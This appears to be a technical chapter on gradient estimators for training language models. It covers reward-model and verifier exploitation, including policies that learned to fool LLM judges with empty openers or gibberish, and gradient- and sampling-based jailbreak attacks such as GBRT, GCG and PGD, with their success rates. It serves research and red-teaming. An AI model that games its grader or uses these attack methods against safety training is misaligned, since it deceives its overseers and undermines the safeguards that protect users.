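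The token adjustment uses the correct answer as a hint. For each reasoning token, it takes the log-probability when the prompt includes the correct answer and subtracts the log-probability under the starting model without the hint. Tokens with a larger difference get more of the reply's advantage. The method doesn't differentiate the reward, and it still uses GRPO's update.

Without strict limits on the adjustment, average accuracy on the general tests fell from 36.37% to 34.31%, and the policy's distance from its starting point fluctuated widely. Piao and Park therefore clip extreme values and keep the adjustment too small to reverse the sign of a reply's advantage. In mathematics and science, the final method beats the plain log-probability reward by 2.48 points, but the lead falls to 1.2 points without one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%.

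### Dividing a judge's verdict among the tokens

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's gradient to decide how much credit each token gets, as GeneralThinker does with its hint. It applies this method to open-ended questions in medicine and science, where the judge checks each reply against a list of criteria. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

Training on one criterion works as follows:

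1. The policy writes a reply in ordinary tokens, and the judge writes a true or false verdict on it.
2. If the verdict is true, a program backpropagates from the verdict's log-probability to the embedding of each token in the reply.
3. It multiplies each gradient by the token's own embedding, which gives one number per token, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1.
4. Each token's reward is its share of the criterion's points. A token's return is its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens.
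5. A version of GRPO standardises these returns and uses them to weight the tokens' scores.

The judge's gradient stops at the embeddings and doesn't reach the policy's weights. A misleading gradient between token embeddings can therefore assign credit to the wrong tokens, but it can't change the judge's verdict or push the policy towards an embedding that matches no token.

The multiplication in step 3 comes from a linear approximation. The sum of the products over the reply estimates how much the verdict's log-probability would fall if every embedding were replaced by zeros. A reply made of zeros isn't text, and the approximation may be inaccurate over such a large change. The softmax also makes every share positive, even for a token that counted against the verdict.

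A less obvious problem with step 4 is that it leaves earlier rewards out of each token's return. This is safe when the token couldn't have influenced those rewards, but here it could, because each one is a share of the judge's score for the finished reply. The method's average update is therefore not the gradient of the judge's expected score. In a four-token reply that earns one point, for example, the shares might be 0.10, 0.71, 0.10 and 0.10 after rounding. The returns are then 1, 0.90, 0.19 and 0.10, so the first token gets more credit than the second, which mattered most to the judge's score. For any criterion with positive points, returns decline along the reply, and the judge's gradient affects only where they decline fastest.

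It still worked well in the experiments. These scores are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and a separate 30-billion-parameter model did the grading. RuscaRL, another method that rewards whole replies, uses the criteria to guide the policy's exploration.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
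| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Shares from gradient size, L1 norm | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Shares from gradient size, L2 norm | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Grad2Reward beat GRPO by 0.4 to 5.4 points on all four tests with each of three policies, and a second grader from a different model family ranked the two methods in the same order every time. On the two medical tests, Grad2Reward needed a little over half as many training steps as GRPO to reach the same score, though each step includes extra backward passes through the judge. It also beat a leave-one-out version of whole-reply training on all four tests. Replacing the small judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9, so the gains didn't depend on using a stronger model as the judge.

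The two norm-based versions use only the gradient's size, not its direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these versions also beat GRPO, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the trained GRPO scores, both versions score higher on RaR-Medicine and ResearchQA and lower on HealthBench and RaR-Science. Using gradients to divide credit therefore doesn't always help.

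The norm-based versions also have declining returns, so their mixed results suggest that the decline alone doesn't explain Grad2Reward's success. Equal or random shares would test this directly, since they would give declining returns without using the judge's gradient. Zhang and colleagues tried neither, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gradient.

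## What each estimator does when the reward is wrong

Every grader makes mistakes, and training on a faulty grader can raise the measured reward without improving the replies. The pathwise estimator appears more dangerous in that case because it seems to exploit the reward model's errors faster. It computes the direction in which the model's score rises fastest, so a nearby error seems to pull the policy straight towards it, whereas a score-function learner has to find the error by chance through sampling.

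The reasoning leaves out what the two estimators have in common. They are two ways of estimating the same gradient.

### The same objective

If both estimators are unbiased, their average update is $\nabla J$, where $J$ is the expected measured reward, including its errors. With small steps and enough samples, both therefore take a policy along the same path from the same start, even if that path leads to a policy that scores well because of an error in the reward.

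A KL penalty makes the point sharper. For one prompt, a single policy maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}.$$

In the earlier fraction question, the starting probabilities were 0.5 for "1/2", 0.3 for "1/4" and 0.2 for "0.5". Suppose a faulty reward model gives each correct answer a score of 1 and the wrong answer, "1/4", a score of 2. The best policy by this measure then writes "1/4" 54% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 76% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. The formula for this policy includes the scores of real replies but not how the trainer estimated the gradient.

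Any difference between the estimators must therefore come from elsewhere. A less noisy estimator makes more progress in the same number of updates, which is enough to explain why image generators reached over-optimisation sooner with pathwise training. The trainer may also use a more random policy with one estimator than with the other. Soft tokens bias the gradient, and noise can determine which of several equally rewarded solutions a policy learns.

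### A small error with a steep slope

The role of randomness is easiest to see with a continuous output. Suppose a policy draws a number $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The true reward is $x$, so training should always raise $\mu$. The reward model returns $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its error never exceeds 0.01, but the slope of the error reaches 10, ten times the slope of the true reward. At most points, the reward model's derivative is therefore mostly error.

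However, the policy responds to the average over its outputs, and the error contributes

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\left[0.01\sin(1000x)\right] = 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000\mu).$$

The error goes through a full cycle every 0.0063. With $\sigma=0.01$, the outputs spread over several cycles, the rises and falls cancel, and the exponential factor is about $2\times10^{-22}$. With $\sigma=0.0001$, nearly all the outputs fall on one side of one ripple and the factor is 0.995. These averages hold for both estimators. The noise around them differs, as the following figures for $\mu=0$ show:

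| Policy noise $\sigma$ | Average gradient from the error, either estimator | Standard deviation of one pathwise estimate | Standard deviation of one score-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically 0 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.0001 | 9.95 | 0.07 | 14 |

For the most random of these policies, the steep slope makes the pathwise estimator less accurate but doesn't push it towards the error. For the least random, one pathwise draw is enough to follow the error, while the score-function estimator needs about 200 draws to reduce its noise to a tenth of the gradient. So the claim is partly true for nearly deterministic policies. But a less noisy gradient also follows the true reward sooner, and this example can't show that either estimator is better in the long run.

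The two estimators may still give different results in practice, because only the score-function estimator needs a random policy. As $\sigma$ shrinks, score-function estimates become too noisy to use, while pathwise estimates keep working. A trainer who differentiates the reward can therefore use a policy with almost no randomness, which no longer averages out the ripples in the reward.

In this example, the error does harm by stopping the policy from improving, not by letting it exploit the reward. The slope of the measured reward is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, so a policy with no noise stops at the top of a ripple within 0.0063 of where it started, having gained at most 0.02 from the error. Serious exploitation takes a large error. An error of $5\sin(x)$ has half the ripple's maximum slope, but it can add 5 to the measured reward. It also keeps practically all of its gradient even at $\sigma=0.01$,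 so both estimators would climb it.

### Errors between tokens

When a policy samples tokens, the reward model scores only real text. Soft tokens are blends of embeddings, which the reward model was not trained on, so its errors on those inputs also matter.

Suppose a reward model scores "good" at 0.2 and "great" at 0.3, but scores an even blend of their embeddings at 0.9. A policy trained on blends learns to give the two words about equal probability, and its training reward gets close to 0.9. When it has to write one of them, its average score is 0.25. A policy trained with the score-function estimator would have learned to write "great" and scored 0.3.

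The straight-through estimator avoids this problem because the reward model scores real tokens, but misleading slopes between tokens can still reverse its updates. Testing the reward model on held-out text can't reveal either problem.

In a language model, the pathwise estimator is therefore affected by the reward's errors on real text, as the score-function estimator is, and also by its errors between tokens. A bad result alone isn't enough to tell which errors caused it. For instance, the large KL divergence of Nel's GRADE-STE policy could come from misleading slopes, or from a sentiment classifier that overrates certain stock phrases, which training with any estimator would eventually find.

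### Errors that sampling finds

The strongest argument for the score-function estimator is that it can reinforce only replies that the policy has produced. If one reply in a million triggers an error in the grader, a run with 320 replies has a 0.03% chance of producing one. This protection weakens as the number of replies grows, with the chance rising to 39% after 500,000 replies and over 99% after five million.

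A single wrongly accepted reply can also get a large weight. If the policy can't solve a prompt, that reply may be the only one in its group to receive any reward. In a group of eight, GRPO then gives it a weight of 2.65, the same as it would give a correct reply.

The training runs in *From Accuracy to Robustness* show the delay. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a language model re-examined the ones the rules rejected. As an independent check, GPT-4o regraded the replies to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With the researchers' own fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the training reward tracked GPT-4o's grades for about 450 iterations, then surged while those grades fell. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, which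 the verifier accepted.

Fine-tuning had made this verifier more accurate on a fixed test. The version without fine-tuning was not exploited during the same training, even though it accepted gibberish in 20.8% of direct tests, compared with 10.6% for the fine-tuned version, and empty symbols in 23.6%, compared with 29.5%. The researchers suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find these weaknesses. If so, a training run without exploitation is poor evidence that a verifier is sound, because a stronger policy or a longer run might find weaknesses that this one missed. A different kind of verifier, which outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted almost none of the nonsense, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grade throughout training.

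Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged each reply by comparing it with a reference answer and returning yes or no. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

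They then tried ten empty or generic replies, including a blank space and a colon, on judges released up to 2025. The replies contained no answer to any of the questions, so every acceptance was an error:

| Judge | Average acceptance over five question sets | Highest acceptance for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
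| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' own 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Similar wording also worked. GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as an answer to 16.1% of the school word problems in GSM8K. Because this error covers a family of short, common phrases that a policy can easily sample, it is more like the broad error of $5\sin(x)$ than the fine ripple.

To make the repaired judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 worked solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. When they left the question out of the prompt, the Qwen judge's average acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Differences in prompts and questions may explain why the same Qwen model accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time in *From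 Accuracy to Robustness*.

*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that weaker judges may also pass wrong answers that are excessively long, but it reports no measurements of this.

In both sets of training runs, the policies learned to write gibberish and empty openers even though the trainer used only the grader's verdicts and no gradient from the grader.

### When accepted errors take over

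Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of exploitation grows. Their verifier accepts every correct reply and some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct reply, $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error, and $p = p_G+p_H$ the total probability of acceptance. The expected reward is $p$, so it doesn't distinguish correct replies from accepted errors.

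They assume that the policy follows the exact gradient of $p$ in continuous time. Their results therefore describe the average path of any unbiased estimator. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the average scores, in the sense of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, of correct replies, accepted errors and rejected replies, and let $q = p_H/p$ be the wrong share of accepted replies. The log-odds of an accepted error against a correct reply change at the rate

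$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is positive if the changes that make correct replies more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct replies. The second term is never negative. It grows with $q$ because errors that are already common contribute more to the gradient.

In the simplest case, each kind has one reply with its own logit, and the rate reduces to $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, so the more common accepted reply extends its lead. If the probabilities start at 0.30 for the correct reply, 0.40 for the accepted error and 0.30 for the rejected reply, both accepted replies gain at first, and the correct one peaks at about 0.35. It then declines while the reward continues to rise, so a trainer who watches only the reward would miss the decline. When acceptance reaches 0.99, the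 correct reply has fallen to 0.28 and the error has risen to 0.71.

Noise can also matter in this example. If the correct reply and the error start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equally likely. But a small batch will usually contain more of one than the other, and the formula then widens the gap. A noisier estimator therefore makes the outcome depend more on chance.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the errors either. By the formula for $\pi^*$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of every accepted reply to a prompt by the same factor, so the share of accepted replies that are wrong doesn't change.

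Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on what the trainer can learn from the verifier. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted reply is correct and one where some are wrong. The prompts, replies, verdicts and gradients have the same distribution in both, so a monitor that sees only the training record raises the alarm equally often in each. The derivative of a reward model wouldn't help, since it comes from the same grader. The limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible task, so a monitor with information about the task may still catch errors.

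### A verifier that checks the last two digits

To test the theory, Moya and colleagues gave a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model the task of replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt. A reply is correct if all 12 output digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt includes a hint whose last pair is right and whose first ten digits contain a mistake, so a policy that copies the hint gets full reward for a wrong answer. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected replies, so that it started with some tendency to produce each kind. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, or 320 replies, with no KL penalty.

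Their remedy is to audit some accepted replies, which reveals whether each one is correct. The program uses the audits to estimate $\hat h$, the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, and $\hat g$, the gradient of acceptance. Both are score-function estimates with leave-one-out baselines. If the program audits only a quarter of the accepted replies, it multiplies each error it finds by four, which keeps $\hat h$ unbiased. The plain correction pushes the weights against $\hat h$. The projected correction first removes the part of $\hat h$ that lies along $\hat g$:

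$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g\cdot\hat h}{\|\hat g\|^2}\,\hat g.$$

Moving against $v$ leaves acceptance roughly unchanged, so whatever probability the errors lose goes to correct replies. The results on new prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained policy, were as follows:

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
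| With plain correction, all accepted replies audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With projected correction, all audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| With projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Under GRPO, the reward rose almost to its maximum while correct answers nearly disappeared. An average of 72 audits per run was enough to reverse this. The projection itself made little difference to the final result, and the plain correction did as well or slightly better. The projection helped earlier in training, though. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected version was correct 85.0% of the time on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the plain version.

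The task makes exploitation unusually easy. The hint puts a rewarded wrong answer in every prompt, and accepted wrong replies outnumbered correct ones from the start, both in this run and in another with a different mixture. In a simpler simulated problem where only 10% of accepted replies were wrong at the start, correctness and reward rose together. The audits were also perfectly accurate and took no effort, because a program could check all 12 digits. On a real task with such a checker, the trainer would use it as the verifier.

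### Over-optimisation curves

Learned reward models give a real-valued score, so researchers usually measure exploitation as a curve. They use a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and train a smaller proxy on its labels. They then optimise the language model against the proxy and track the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levels off or falls.

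*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20, and it is back down to 1.35 at a divergence of 64. The same formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences take the place of the gold score. A quadratic function of $d$ fits about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. DPO's place on the list matters here, because it neither differentiates a reward model nor samples replies to be scored by one, and it over-optimises anyway.

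A bound in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, helps to explain why the method matters so little. For any policy $\pi$ and function $f$, the average of $f$ under $\pi$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^f]$. Suppose true rewards under the starting policy are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and set $f = t(r-\mu)$ for some positive $t$. A policy with divergence $K$ then gains at most

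$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}, \quad\text{which is smallest at } t = \frac{\sqrt{2K}}{\sigma} \text{ and equals } \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

At a divergence of 8, the average true reward can rise by at most four standard deviations, however the trainer got there.

The amount of preference data puts a second limit on the gain in true reward. With $M$ comparisons, the proxy has information about at most $2M$ replies. If a share $p$ of those suit a given prompt, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, which is roughly the gain from taking the best of $1+2pM$ random draws. This limit rises very slowly with $M$. If every reply suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 37%. Once the divergence passes $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit on true reward, but it can still raise the proxy's score.

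Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. The result was nearly the same whether they picked the best of up to 8,192 replies by proxy score or reweighted the replies with the formula for $\pi^*$. Both methods use samples from the starting model, and the researchers leave tests with trained policies to later work.

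### Whether the estimators find different solutions

An online dispute in 2026 was about whether direct gradients produce better-behaved models than policy gradients do. One side proposed models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words, so that the trainer could backpropagate from known good answers through the whole chain of reasoning, with no learned grader for the policy to exploit. Critics answered that score-function methods and evolution strategies can also use the log-probability of the known answer as the reward. All of these methods lower the same loss. If one is safer, it must be because it tends to settle on more benign solutions among those that fit the training data equally well, and nobody had shown that it does.

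The proposal's defender shifted the argument to efficiency, saying that if sampled methods learn too slowly from known answers, trainers will in practice use reward models, with all their errors. One critic accepted that direct gradients have a big advantage in sample efficiency. Another granted that they need much less computation but doubted that they need fewer samples. Both objected that people can't read reasoning made of vectors.

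Neither side offered an experiment, but VeriFree weakens the efficiency argument. It trains reasoning in ordinary words on known answers, without a grader, and it matched training with a model-based verifier. It works best when answers are short and have few correct phrasings, so the efficiency argument still partly holds for long, open-ended answers. The claim about benign solutions remains open. Two methods with the same objective can reach different solutions, as the effect of noise on two equally rewarded replies shows, but that effect doesn't favour the correct reply.

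A direct test would train the same starting model against the same reward model with each estimator, then have an independent grader score checkpoints at equal KL divergence. Nel's four methods ended at very different divergences, and the only grader was the reward model used in training. The speech experiments with DiffRO and GRPO used independent recognisers but didn't match the policies' divergence, and the image-generator studies compared the estimators at equal training effort rather than equal divergence. Aouad and colleagues measure divergence and use a separate gold model, but neither of their methods differentiates the proxy. If a straight-through policy did worse than a score-function policy at the same divergence, the most likely cause would be misleading slopes between tokens, since the reward model's errors on real text would be the same for both.

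## Experiments in attacking language models

Training changes a language model's weights to raise the expected reward on given prompts. An attack can use the same estimators to change the prompt instead, keeping the weights fixed and using a reward that is high when the reply is harmful. Developers attack their own models this way to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. A prompt that gets around a model's safety training is called a jailbreak.

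### The prompt as the variable

For a prompt $x$ and a grader that scores the harmfulness of a reply as $R(y)$, the attacker looks for the prompt that maximises

$$J(x) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(y).$$

In an attack, as in training, the reward can't be differentiated through the sampled reply. The prompt is also made of tokens, so an attack can't adjust it by tiny amounts the way training adjusts weights.

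To use gradients, attackers write the prompt as a table $X$ with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary token. In a real prompt, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the entries can take values in between, each row is a soft token and the derivative with respect to $X$ exists. The attacker must then convert the soft tokens back into real ones, because a chatbot accepts only text.

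An attacker may be able to use two gradients. The target's gradient measures how the probability of a reply changes with the prompt, and computing it requires the target's weights. The grader's gradient measures how the harm score changes with the reply. A trainer always has the policy's weights but may lack the grader's. An attacker can choose a grader whose weights are available, but often lacks the target's weights because the target is a commercial model.

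| Design | Target's gradient | Grader's gradient | Replies used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through a classifier | Needed | Needed | Made of soft tokens |
| Likelihood of one fixed reply | Needed | No grader | Written in advance |
| Sampled replies with a judge | Needed | Not needed | Mostly written by the target |
| Trained attacker model | Not needed | Not needed | Written by the target |

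### Backpropagating through a safety classifier

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) applies the pathwise estimator to the whole chain from prompt to safety score. Its method, GBRT, learns a probability for every vocabulary token at each position of a short prompt. GBRT draws soft tokens from these probabilities with Gumbel-softmax and feeds them to the target model. The target's reply also consists of soft tokens, and a safety classifier estimates the probability that the reply is safe. Backpropagation runs from that probability through the classifier and every decoding step to the prompt. For testing, GBRT picks the most probable token at each position, and the target replies in ordinary tokens.

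As with other soft-token methods, the target and the grader must share a vocabulary. Here both were two-billion-parameter versions of LaMDA, a Google language model. GBRT can't be used on a model behind an API or with a grader made of non-differentiable rules.

Wichers and colleagues compared GBRT with a score-function method that they reproduced from earlier work. That method uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts. They collected 200 prompts from each method and counted the unique ones that led to an unsafe reply. A separate classifier with eight billion parameters graded the replies. They also tested several variants of GBRT. One penalizes prompts that don't resemble natural text, another hides the prompt from the classifier during the search, and a third trains a language model to write the prompts.

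| Method | Unsafe, judged on the reply alone | Unsafe, judged on prompt and reply | Unsafe by the classifier used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 12% | 33% | 71% |
| GBRT with a realism penalty | 62% | 86% | 94% |
| GBRT with the prompt hidden | 57% | 42% | 24% |
| GBRT with a prompt-writing model | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Prompts written by people | 4% | 3% | 1% |

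When judged on the reply alone, plain GBRT only matches reinforcement learning. The large gains came from changing the search's reward while keeping the same estimator.

The fairest comparison of estimators is between reinforcement learning and the GBRT variant that also trains a prompt-writing model. The difference in success rate, 19% against 12%, is a little under two standard errors, and Wichers and colleagues trained the final GBRT model only once. All of that model's prompts were in German, in which the safety classifier was probably less reliable. The model's apparent success rate was 24% before the researchers translated the replies into English for grading.

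Wichers and colleagues also tuned the gradient methods more, trying 500 to 1,000 configurations for each and at most 40 for reinforcement learning, although a reinforcement-learning run took about two hours and most GBRT runs took a few minutes. Reinforcement learning produced more readable prompts. Two of the researchers rated 50 prompts from each method for coherence from 1 to 5, and reinforcement learning scored 5.0 while the GBRT versions scored between 1.4 and 2.9. But the reinforcement-learning prompts were repetitive, and drawing 400 instead of 200 raised the number of unique successes only from 22 to 24.

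Plain GBRT exploited the classifier used in its search. That classifier marked 71% of the results as unsafe, but the independent one agreed on only 33%. Some of the replies were harmless fragments of web formatting code. Because the final prompts and replies were real text, the gap reflects the classifier's errors on real text as well as any misleading gradients during the search. Reinforcement learning showed no such gap, but it found few prompts that its own classifier counted as successes, so the comparison can't show that score-function training resists exploitation.

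After Wichers and colleagues trained the target to avoid unsafe replies, 20% of plain GBRT's prompts still succeeded, judged on the reply alone, while none of the prompts from reinforcement learning did. The version of GBRT that hides the prompt fell to 3%, so the ranking of the gradient methods also depended on the target.

Training the original target on 224 of the attack prompts reduced plain GBRT's success rate from 12% to 2%, and the success rate of the version with the hidden prompt from 57% to 10%.

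### One fixed reply and exact rescoring

An attacker can avoid both the grader and the sampled reply by choosing a target reply in advance. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use an opening in which the model agrees to the request, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will continue. If $y^\star$ is that opening, the attack minimises

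$$L(x) = -\log \pi(y^\star\mid x).$$

The target model can compute this probability exactly in one forward pass, just as it can compute the probability of a reference answer in training. The prompt is then the only discrete part of the problem.

Their method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, adds a string of tokens to the request and improves it one token at a time:

1. A program differentiates $L$ with respect to every entry of $X$. This gives a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change if any token in the added string became any other token.
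2. It shortlists the replacements with the best estimates at each position.
3. It draws a random selection of prompts, each with one replacement from the shortlists.
4. It runs the target on each of these real prompts, computes the exact loss, and keeps the prompt with the lowest.

The fourth step matters because the slope at one token may be a poor guide to the loss at another. Suppose the loss is the earlier example $(b-0.45)^2$ and the current token is $b=0$. The straight-line estimate favours switching to $b=1$, but the switch raises the loss. GCG computes both losses and rejects the switch, which a method that relied on the gradient alone would make. Rescoring can't recover a good token that a misleading slope has kept off the shortlist.

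Rescoring also takes most of the computation. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that such attacks typically make more than 100,000 calls to the target model.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then tests them exactly. Unlike GCG, it picks one position beforehand and tests replacements only there. On Vicuna, an open chat model, GCG made the target produce the exact chosen string for 88% of 100 requests, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt and none for an attack based on Gumbel-softmax. GCG and AutoPrompt use the same kind of gradient, and Zou and colleagues found that GCG did much better even when both tested the same number of candidates per step. Most of the difference between the two therefore comes from GCG's broader search.

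Zou and colleagues also tested prompts optimised on open models against 2023 commercial models, whose gradients they didn't have. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Such transfer isn't dependable. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which GCG prompts optimised for one model failed on others.

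Geisler and colleagues' 2024 method keeps the fixed reply but searches among soft prompts, and shows that soft tokens can work when the attacker controls them carefully. After each gradient step, the program projects every row of $X$ back to the nearest list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. To do this, it subtracts the same number from every entry in the row and sets negative results to zero. For example, if a step leaves the weights at 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05, subtracting 0.10 gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0. A softmax would keep every token in the blend because it never produces an exact zero. In one example, the projection reduced the possible tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about ten.

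A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weights are spread. The program then takes the largest weight in each row, tests the resulting real prompt, and keeps the best one found so far. This method, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore also relies on exact scores of real prompts, though it tests only one per step.

| Attack on Vicuna 7B | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
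|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD's advantage is speed, but its time per request comes from running 25 attacks in parallel and dividing the total time by 25. An attack counted as successful if the reply passed a string-matching test, which doesn't establish that the reply was harmful. This looser test may explain why the Gumbel-softmax attack reached 40% success here but produced no exact matches in Zou and colleagues' experiment.

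Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's gain over Gumbel-softmax to the choice of relaxation. The second projection lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01, so its contribution is uncertain.

### Sampled replies and a black-box judge

The probability of a fixed reply is a poor measure of whether an attack achieves its goal. In one attack on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, GCG raised the probability of the chosen opening to over 60%, but the model followed it with harmless text. A better search would only have raised that probability further.

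Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, return to the expected harm score $J$ and estimate its gradient with the score-function estimator:

$$\nabla_X J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid X)}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_X\log\pi(y\mid X)\right].$$

This is the training formula differentiated with respect to the prompt instead of the weights. The attack needs the target's weights to differentiate the log-probability of each reply, but needs only a score from the judge. The fixed-reply attack is a special case in which the only "sample" is the chosen opening and its reward is always 1.

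The judge is a neural network and could in principle supply a gradient, but Geisler and colleagues found that its score was nearly always close to 0 or 1, where the slope is close to zero. To give the search more guidance, they also score shortened versions of each reply, which requires no derivative.

The estimator uses leave-one-out baselines, which give every reply a weight of zero when all the scores are equal. Geisler and colleagues therefore adjust the baseline to make every reply less likely if all are harmless and more likely if all are harmful.

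Early in an attack on a well-defended model, nearly all sampled replies are refusals. The attack therefore uses up to four selected replies: the usual compliant opening, a random sample, the reply formed by always taking the most probable token, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. The estimate is biased because only one of the four is a random sample.

Geisler and colleagues put this objective into both GCG and PGD and otherwise left the attacks nearly unchanged. They tested them on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

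| Target | GCG, fixed reply | GCG, sampled replies | PGD, fixed reply | PGD, sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective raised every success rate, though the gain for PGD on Llama 2 is small enough to be chance.

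For GCG, the same judge supplied the reward and decided the final success rate, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its errors. For PGD, a different judge guided the search, so the gains of 30 points on the larger Gemma model and 12 on Llama 3 suggest that exploitation isn't the main explanation. Geisler and colleagues also found no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples.

They then attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful replies. GCG's success rate was 2% with the fixed reply and 23% with sampled replies. The rate reached 50% when they replaced the compliant opening with a harmful reply from a successful attack on the undefended model, but that figure covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. If these were the 73% in the table, the rate over all 200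 requests could be as low as 37%.

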